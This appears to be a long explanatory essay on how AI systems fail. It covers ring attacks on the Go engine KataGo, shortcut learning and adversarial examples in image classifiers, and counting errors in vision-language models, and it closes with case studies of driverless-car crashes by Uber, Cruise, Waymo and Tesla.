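In an undated podcast interview adapted by Go Magic, the host called the attack research "a year or two" old. Wu said that KataGo by then correctly judged the "vast majority" of the ring positions it had once misjudged, but he considered the research problem unsolved. The number of liberties, the eyes and the size of the ring can combine in so many ways that the network will probably still get some arrangements wrong, however many examples the developers add.

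This is compatible with the new adversaries' high win rates, because Wu was describing positions that people had collected, whereas an adversary searches for the exceptions and steers every game towards them.

KataGo has since changed the design of its network. Version 1.16.5, from May 2026, included experimental support for training transformers, but the playing engine could not yet run them. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, made this possible, and the project described the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. On 25 August it uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and announced that self-play would switch to them shortly.

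Transformers may help somewhat with patterns that extend across the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated transformer layers with conventional ones and raised their program's win rate in full-size Go from 53.6 to 60.9 per cent. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to ring attacks, so transformers alone are unlikely to remove the weakness. The latest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began to release that month or the transformers that followed in 2026.

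### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He told reporters he had chosen the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called the match the first official series that a human had won against KataGo under this handicap format.

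He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the first game, KataGo's unusual second move upset his preparation, and he resigned after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 102 he cut a large KataGo group in two and won the fight that followed. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points.

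Shin won through good ordinary play from a position where he was already well ahead, and KataGo reduced his lead in both games he won. None of these reports describes a ring attack or a gift. The time limits also helped him. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

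The match is therefore evidence about the gap in average strength between KataGo and the best human. That gap may be smaller than some analysts thought when they suggested that a human might need a six-stone handicap. But the match had only three games, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Pelrine beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, but that win was evidence about its worst-case performance.

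Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect", because it did not take desperate risks even when it was behind. A human player who was 18 points behind would probably have gambled. Self-play may explain why KataGo did not, because it chooses its moves as if its opponent plays as well as it does.

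## How image recognition fails on plain pictures

Image recognisers can score as well as people on a standard test and still mislabel pictures that no person would. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a network can do well on both by using a rule that has little to do with the object. Much of the best-known evidence dates from before 2020, and some newer models have nearly caught up with people on some of the tests behind it. But when asked to count the legs or ears in a picture altered to show an unusual number, models that handle both images and text still often give the usual one.

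### Shortcuts

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that give each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue, and it assigns a probability to each of its labels. For years researchers mostly trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The best networks passed the human score on ImageNet about a decade ago.

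Suppose nearly every cow in the training and test photos stands on grass. A network that labels any brown shape on a green background as a cow will then get nearly all the cows right in both sets. It will fail on a cow on a beach, but the test set has hardly any photos like that, so the score doesn't reveal the problem.

In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues called many such cases shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test but fails when conditions change, because it isn't the rule people had in mind. KataGo's way of judging groups, which works on nearly every shape except a ring, fits this description. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which classifiers could still label a picture correctly after researchers had removed the object and left only the background.

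Networks can also identify an object by its texture instead of its shape. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People call this picture a cat, but standard networks tended to call it an elephant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that networks such as ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design, go by the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials. This works well in ordinary photographs, because wrinkled grey skin nearly always belongs to an elephant, and a network can recognise the skin without working out the animal's outline.

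The usual measure, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out, is

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

The shape bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that picks the shape 20 times and the texture 60 times in 100 trials has a shape bias of 25 per cent, but so does one that picks the shape twice, the texture 6 times and matches neither in the other 92. The pictures are also flawed, because some of the supposed textures contain recognisable outlines of the second object.

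In the original pictures, the texture also fills the background, so there is far more of it than in a normal photograph. When the visual-anagram study removed the background texture, ordinary networks gained about as much shape bias as others had gained from special training against texture. Part of the preference for texture therefore came from the way Geirhos and colleagues built the test.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still rely mainly on texture, while networks whose training also used language relied markedly more on shape. The experiment used small pictures from a reduced version of ImageNet, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

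### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Most photographs of a school bus show it upright, from the front or the side, at a moderate distance. Alcorn and colleagues tested how image recognition systems handle objects in other poses. They bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 most realistic, of which 20 were vehicles and 10 were other things found on streets, such as traffic lights. All 30 belonged to ImageNet categories.

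The researchers first checked that Google's Inception-v3 classifier could recognise their computer-generated images. It labelled 83 per cent of them correctly when the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, compared with 77 per cent of real ImageNet photographs. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain background, in bright, medium and dim light. The classifier was right only 3.09 per cent of the time for the median object.

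Inception-v3 gave the median object 240 different wrong labels, counting only mistakes it made with at least 70 per cent confidence. Turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a pose it had recognised could be enough to cause an error. Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet also failed on more than 99 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and an object detector trained on different photographs failed on 75.5 per cent. Alcorn and colleagues added some of the difficult poses to the training data, but this did little to improve recognition of other objects in the same category.

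The 3 per cent figure makes the classifier look worse than it would in most practical use, because many of the random positions put the object far from the camera, where it appeared small in the picture. The study also did not measure how well people did on the same pictures.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and AI systems using 147 computer images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. They offered two labels for each image, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows the results for people with unlimited time, five of the best image classifiers, and three of the models that also handle text.

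| Who or what chose the label | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The researchers picked nearly half of the rotated images because another classifier, EfficientNet, got them wrong, which could have biased the test against networks in general. But on the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, people were still almost perfect, while the best of the five classifiers scored 82 per cent.

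By 2024, at least one AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, could recognise rotated objects almost as well as people, scoring within about a percentage point of them. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with newer models.

Models are much worse at judging how far an object has turned than at detecting that it has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models correctly judged whether an object had turned in 84 per cent of cases. When asked to compare the size of the turn with 90 degrees, they scored 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent they would get by guessing. People scored 93 per cent.

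### Adversarial examples

An attacker can also leave the object as it is and change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the usual condition is

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change the attacker may make to any single value. The altered picture is an adversarial example if the network changes its label although a person would not. Other versions of the definition limit the total size of the change instead.

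A simple linear model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score by ε times the size of that weight, and the total shift is

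ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let them run from 0 to 1, and let ε be 1/255, a single step of brightness on an ordinary screen. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, their absolute values add up to 1,505, and the attack shifts the score by 1,505/255, or about 5.9. Suppose the original score was −3, which a standard conversion turns into a 5 per cent probability of "cat". The new score is 2.9, a probability of about 95 per cent. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and can't change any further in one direction.)

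Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score, because about half raise it and half lower it. Their typical combined effect is the effect of one change multiplied by the square root of 150,528. This is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the effect of the attack. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

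In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to slight changes in an image because they behave almost like linear models over small distances. An attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error most, and repeat this while keeping the total change to each pixel within a limit, ε.

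Developers can defend a classifier by training it on adversarial examples. As with KataGo's training against ring attacks, this takes a lot of computing and usually makes the classifier somewhat worse at ordinary pictures.

### Fragile features and crowded networks

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the network gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of these patterns help predict the label. Photographs of cats, for example, may share faint regularities, and a network trained only to get labels right will use them. A tiny change to the image can erase or reverse these regularities.

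In one experiment, they deliberately used wrong labels. For instance, they altered a picture of a dog until a network labelled it a cat, then put it in a new training set as a "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people. A second network trained on such pictures nevertheless learned to label many unaltered photographs correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of cats.

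A newer explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer may need to represent more features than it has numbers. ResNet-18, for example, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories using the 512 numbers in its last layer. Networks can fit the extra features by spreading each one over many numbers and letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any one picture, so they seldom interfere with each other much.

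An attacker can make features interfere with each other. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as if the cat feature were fully present. As in the linear model, the many small contributions add up because the attacker gives them all the same sign.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples made the networks less vulnerable and also reduced the number of features they stored.

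In a real classifier, ResNet-18, the evidence is less direct because nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition there. Gorton and Lewis used a second network, trained to rebuild the classifier's activations from a small number of features. It did this more accurately for versions of ResNet-18 trained on adversarial examples, which suggests that the features in those versions overlapped less. In the final stage of the ordinary classifier, pictures altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples but acknowledge that their results are compatible with several causes.

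In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) went further and used the overlaps between features to predict the attacks. In their small networks, the changes that an attack program found pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones. Their similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random changes score about 0. When a network had as many internal dimensions as there were categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

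They also offered an explanation for why the same altered picture often fools several networks. If the training data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98 per cent of attacks on one also worked on another. With data that allowed different arrangements, only 5 per cent did.

The results were weaker for photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to sort small pictures into ten categories, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two numbers, the overlaps predicted well how an attack would affect the other categories, with a correlation of 0.89, but ordinary accuracy was only 59 per cent. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so crowding in that layer can't have been the main reason, though crowding in earlier layers may have contributed.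 They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

This is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues. The small networks were given artificial data with no fragile patterns, so overlap alone must have caused their errors. But photographs probably contain such patterns, and a network with plenty of space could still learn to rely on them.

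### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models such as GPT and Claude can answer questions about a picture. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses them to produce the answer. These models contain far more knowledge about the world than a classifier with 1,000 labels, and they can answer from that knowledge instead of from what is in the picture.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one leg to 91 familiar animals, making three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. All five had correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures, but they were right about the altered animals 2 per cent of the time.

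The study also covered brand logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The models averaged 17 per cent accuracy over all seven kinds of picture, and in 76 per cent of cases they gave the answer the researchers had predicted from the usual version. For example, they might count three stripes on an Adidas shoe that had four. On Go boards with a line added or removed, they got almost nothing right.

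Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture helped very little. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent, probably because it made the familiar object harder to recognise. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, made similar mistakes.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, uses 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The researchers mostly kept the numbers small, because models also make ordinary counting errors when there are many things to count. With four answers to choose from, 16 models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent.

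When the models got altered pictures wrong, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. If they were only counting badly, their wrong answers would be more evenly spread. They also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number about two-thirds of the time when a part was missing and 22 to 36 per cent of the time when the researchers had added parts.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. The highest score on the altered pictures was 64.6 per cent, by the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4. A high score on normal pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model has counted anything, since a model that recognises a rabbit can give the right number of ears without counting them.

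The two commercial models in the test, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were not their makers' strongest, and the main runs did not let the models reason before answering. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning on for four of the open models, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. Telling the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word like "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have got the usual number by recognising the animal in the picture.

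The problem extends beyond counting. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that models also became much less accurate at judging visible properties of objects when those properties contradicted common sense.

Further training helps mainly with pictures similar to the training examples, as it did with KataGo's rings. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), researchers trained two small models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. The models' accuracy on the altered animals from the study by Vo and colleagues rose from 0 per cent to between 22 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and the training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on the other altered objects.

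### Whether the comparison is fair

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that many comparisons between people and machines confuse performance with competence. Performance is what a system does in a particular test, and competence is what it knows or can do. A student who knows the answer may still fail an exam because the room is too dark to read the questions. Firestone wrote that researchers should put machines and people under similar limits before concluding that they see differently.

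Adversarial examples support this objection. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, but a human eye can't detect a change of one step in brightness. People may resist the attack partly because they can't see the change.

Some experiments suggest that the same changes affect people a little. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these pictures than on ones where the same alterations had been added upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) then gave people as much time as they wanted and asked, for instance, which of two altered copies of a picture looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more often than chance.

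So people and networks probably share some sensitivity to these patterns. But people show only a slight preference between two pictures of a vase, while an attacked network calls the vase a cat, often with high confidence.

Time limits matter more for rotated objects. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the rotated images for 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut off further visual processing, people's accuracy fell from 98.9 to 69.8 per cent, close to the classifiers' 67.1 per cent. When the images stayed up for 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy was 88.4 per cent. The classifiers process each picture in a single pass of fixed length, while people with no time limit took about two seconds. Much of the human advantage may therefore come from the extra processing.

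Even with 40 milliseconds, though, people and networks failed on different pictures. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resembled matches, while people mostly recognised it from its overall structure. People had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline looked like a lampshade, but the networks identified it, probably from the fine pattern on its surface. The networks' errors were much more similar to each other than to people's errors. This fits the earlier evidence that networks rely more on texture and detail, although the researchers' explanations for individual pictures are partly guesswork.

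The altered animals are harder to dismiss as an unfair test. People in the study by Alzahrani and colleagues saw each picture for only a few seconds. One person alone would probably score somewhat lower than their 97.5 per cent, which counts the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. People with limited time also did less well on some of the pictures used by Vo and colleagues, scoring from about 45 to 96 per cent. But lack of time explains little of the models' preference for the usual number, since the four models that could reason before answering did only slightly better.

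Firestone's distinction is still useful, because the models seem to have more competence than their answers suggest. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers produced by the models' image encoders, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the extra leg, but the language models mostly didn't use it. Alzahrani and colleagues found something similar inside two open models, which gave more weight to the altered part of the picture when they answered correctly. Artificially raising this weight in 14 models improved accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, so having the information is not enough.

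The original claim therefore needs narrowing. AI models no longer generally fail to recognise objects in strange poses, and some errors that look like failures to see the picture happen after it has reached the model intact. But a model's accuracy on usual pictures is still a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual ones, even when people find both equally easy. For anyone who relies on the answer, a model's actual performance also matters more than its underlying competence, because a driverless car that registers an overturned school bus but mislabels it can still react wrongly.

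## Where driverless cars have gone wrong, from sensing to steering

In most of the well-documented failures of driverless cars, the sensors had detected the object the car hit. The error came later, when the software labelled the object, predicted its movement or chose a response. Some of these errors were caused by rules that engineers had written, so not all of them are failures of machine learning.

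The evidence comes mainly from crash investigators and recall filings. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, even if the remedy is a software update that every car has already received. Companies write these filings themselves, usually describing an error in a few lines and seldom revealing which parts of the software were trained on data.

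### A label that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. It was still coming out of a bend, where even an attentive driver might not have noticed her yet.

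NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted where an object would go. The software first labelled the object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a goal. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.

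However, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It also assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. The table shows what happened in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
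| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

The positions would have been more useful than the label. Suppose a person is six metres to the left of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. Two positions measured a second apart are enough to predict that the person will reach the path three seconds after the second measurement, whatever label the software assigns. A single position doesn't show movement, and Uber's software discarded the earlier positions each time it changed the label.

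The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk. Without a goal, it could have predicted that she would cross only if it had continuously labelled her as a pedestrian and measured her speed.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for this to work, and the software registered an emergency. It then did not brake for one second, because its rules imposed that delay whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was responsible for handling real emergencies, but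 got no warning during that second.

If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once but increased the braking no faster than its limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These are rough calculations that ignore any delay in the brakes themselves. To avoid her comfortably, the car needed a correct prediction several seconds earlier.

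The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate test with a dummy on a closed track, the factory system also either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

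A person watching the road would probably have prevented the crash too. The car left the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the woman had just entered the lane beside it. NTSB investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. Investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the car's very dark footage suggests.

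Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. The new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself. The new version also included other improvements, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

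More driving on that road would not have solved the problem without such changes. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators had sometimes encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber had trained them to expect it.

### A bus that bends and a pickup towed backwards

A car can also identify a vehicle correctly but wrongly predict how it will move. On 23 March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection.

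The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. At first the car detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software had classified the bus as a vehicle that could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front. It kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward, but the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

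In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise listed three conditions for the error. The car had to detect both sections of the bus, the rear section then had to hide the front completely, and the bus had to slow down close to the car within the next few seconds. Cruise's cars met such buses every day and had driven more than a million miles without a person inside to take over, but they had no other collision of this kind. The fault had been in the software for only about ten weeks, since a release on 12 January.

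Here the software went wrong by relying on a correct assumption, that the front of the bus was still there when it was out of sight. If it had treated the rear section as a separate vehicle, it would probably have braked in time, since that section was in full view and slowing down. A human driver makes the same assumption but would react to the back of the bus getting closer. Cruise called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable" and updated all its cars within two days.

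Two Waymo cars made a different prediction error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars were moving slowly relative to the pickup, neither had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

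Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned sharply to one side. The pickup therefore stayed at an angle to the truck.

Waymo has not published the path its software predicted. Vehicles normally move in the direction they face, and towed vehicles normally follow the tow truck. Either assumption could have led the software to predict that the pickup would leave the lane. A human driver might also be confused by the tow, but wouldn't need to understand it to keep clear of a pickup that was visibly in the way.

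Because every Waymo car ran the same software, a second car in nearly the same situation was likely to repeat the first one's error. One human driver's strange mistake is little guide to what the next driver will do. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the second collision and finished in January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### Gates, chains and a utility pole

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024 after reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA later wrote to the company that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

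A chain across a driveway can be hard for lidar to detect. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, they are almost nine centimetres apart at 50 metres, and a chain one centimetre thick can hang between them. At ten metres the gap is less than two centimetres. The car may therefore receive only a few scattered points until it is close, and software often discards scattered points because rain and dust produce them too. Cameras can help if the chain stands out from its background. A person may also have trouble seeing the chain, but can guess from a post on each side of a private driveway that there might be one.

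These figures are only an illustration, and Waymo's explanation is less specific. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. Some of the cars may therefore have detected a gate and driven into it anyway. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo reported nine more. All 16 happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused injuries.

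Waymo was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It installed improved software across the fleet in November and December 2024. In May 2025, it formally recalled the earlier version, which had run on 1,212 vehicles. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the regulator closed its investigation that July, citing this recall and an earlier one involving a utility pole.

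Waymo claimed only that the new software made such collisions much less likely. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the regulator, describes a later one, in July 2025. A Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for the closed barrier arm of a car park, then moved forward at about 2 mph and touched it. The car had presumably detected the arm, at least at first, since it had stopped for it.

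The collision with the utility pole is easier to explain. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it drove into a wooden pole at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), four things had to coincide:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and Waymo's map showed no hard edge between it and the surface on which the car could drive.
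- The software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo didn't define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. So the car had detected the pole, but its software rated the pole as fairly harmless to hit. A driverless car needs such an estimate because its sensors also detect plastic bags, leaves and steam, and a car that stopped for all of them could hardly drive in a city.

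On most streets, a kerb marked on the map would have kept the car away from the poles despite this mistake, but the map showed no such edge in the alley. Waymo changed how the software responded to poles and added the missing edges to the map for all 672 vehicles. A person parking in the alley would have known that a wooden pole is solid and would not have needed a kerb to avoid it.

### A pedestrian under the car

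In the next case, the software had to work out what had just happened to its own car. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Koopman (2024), an academic at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis partly on Exponent's 86-page report, which Cruise published in redacted form. A second report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers what the company told regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Exponent was also working for Cruise, but its findings are unfavorable to the software.

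Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that, before the impact, the software correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. Carrier Management (2024) adds that the Cruise car detected the first collision and slowed very slightly just before its own collision. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident.

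After the impact, most of the woman's body was out of the lidar's view, but her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on the left side until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024).

The software also classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, although the woman had hit the front. After a frontal collision, the car could have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Because the software had classified the 
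collision as a side impact, the car tried to pull over to the kerb, which would be sensible if another car had scraped its door.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes another error, in which the software had the car's location wrong and failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The car moved forward about 20 feet (six metres), reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the woman with it.

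A human driver who saw a person land in front of the car and then felt a bump would know that the person might be underneath, even if they could see nobody, because people don't vanish. The Cruise software had all the information it needed to reach the same conclusion, since it had tracked a pedestrian until she reached the front of the car. But it failed to connect her disappearance with the collision. In Tempe, Uber's software had also lost useful information about the past, but for a different reason.

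The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying, among other things, that at a meeting the morning after the crash the company had not told it about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software that detects collisions. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected systems.

### Tesla and parked emergency vehicles

Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps a distance from traffic, have repeatedly driven into fire engines and police cars parked on the road. In January 2018, a Tesla was following another vehicle on a motorway in Culver City, California. When that vehicle changed lanes, the Tesla sped up and hit a fire engine stopped at the scene of an earlier accident.

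Car radar measures how fast an object is approaching relative to the car. A parked fire engine approaches at the car's own speed, and so does every road sign, bridge and crash barrier. Older car radars were also poor at measuring height, so a sign above the road could produce much the same echo as a vehicle on it. To avoid braking for every bridge, developers made the software ignore many echoes from stationary objects unless the camera confirmed an obstacle. Uber had also delayed its emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

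The camera has difficulties too. Most vehicles in recorded motorway traffic are moving and face the same way as the car, while a fire engine parked at an angle with its lights flashing is much rarer. If another vehicle hides the fire engine until the last moment, the car also has little time to react.

Even when the software recognises a stationary vehicle, the car needs far more room to brake for it than for a moving one. A car doing 65 mph behind one doing 45 mph has to lose only 20 mph, and braking at 7 m/s², it closes the gap by about six metres. To stop behind a parked vehicle, it has to lose all 65 mph, which takes about 60 metres. The factory system in the Tempe Volvo could prevent a collision only if the difference in speed was no more than 31 mph. Above that, it could only make the impact less severe.

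These explanations fit the earlier crashes best. In 2021 Tesla began building cars without radar that relied on cameras alone, so the filtering of radar echoes can't explain crashes in those cars.

Driver assistance relies on the driver to watch the road, and an attentive driver can see flashing lights from hundreds of metres away. The NTSB listed inattention and overreliance on the automation among the causes of the Culver City crash. It cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the failures are rare. Making a system more reliable, but not fully reliable, can therefore make its driver worse at catching the failures that remain.

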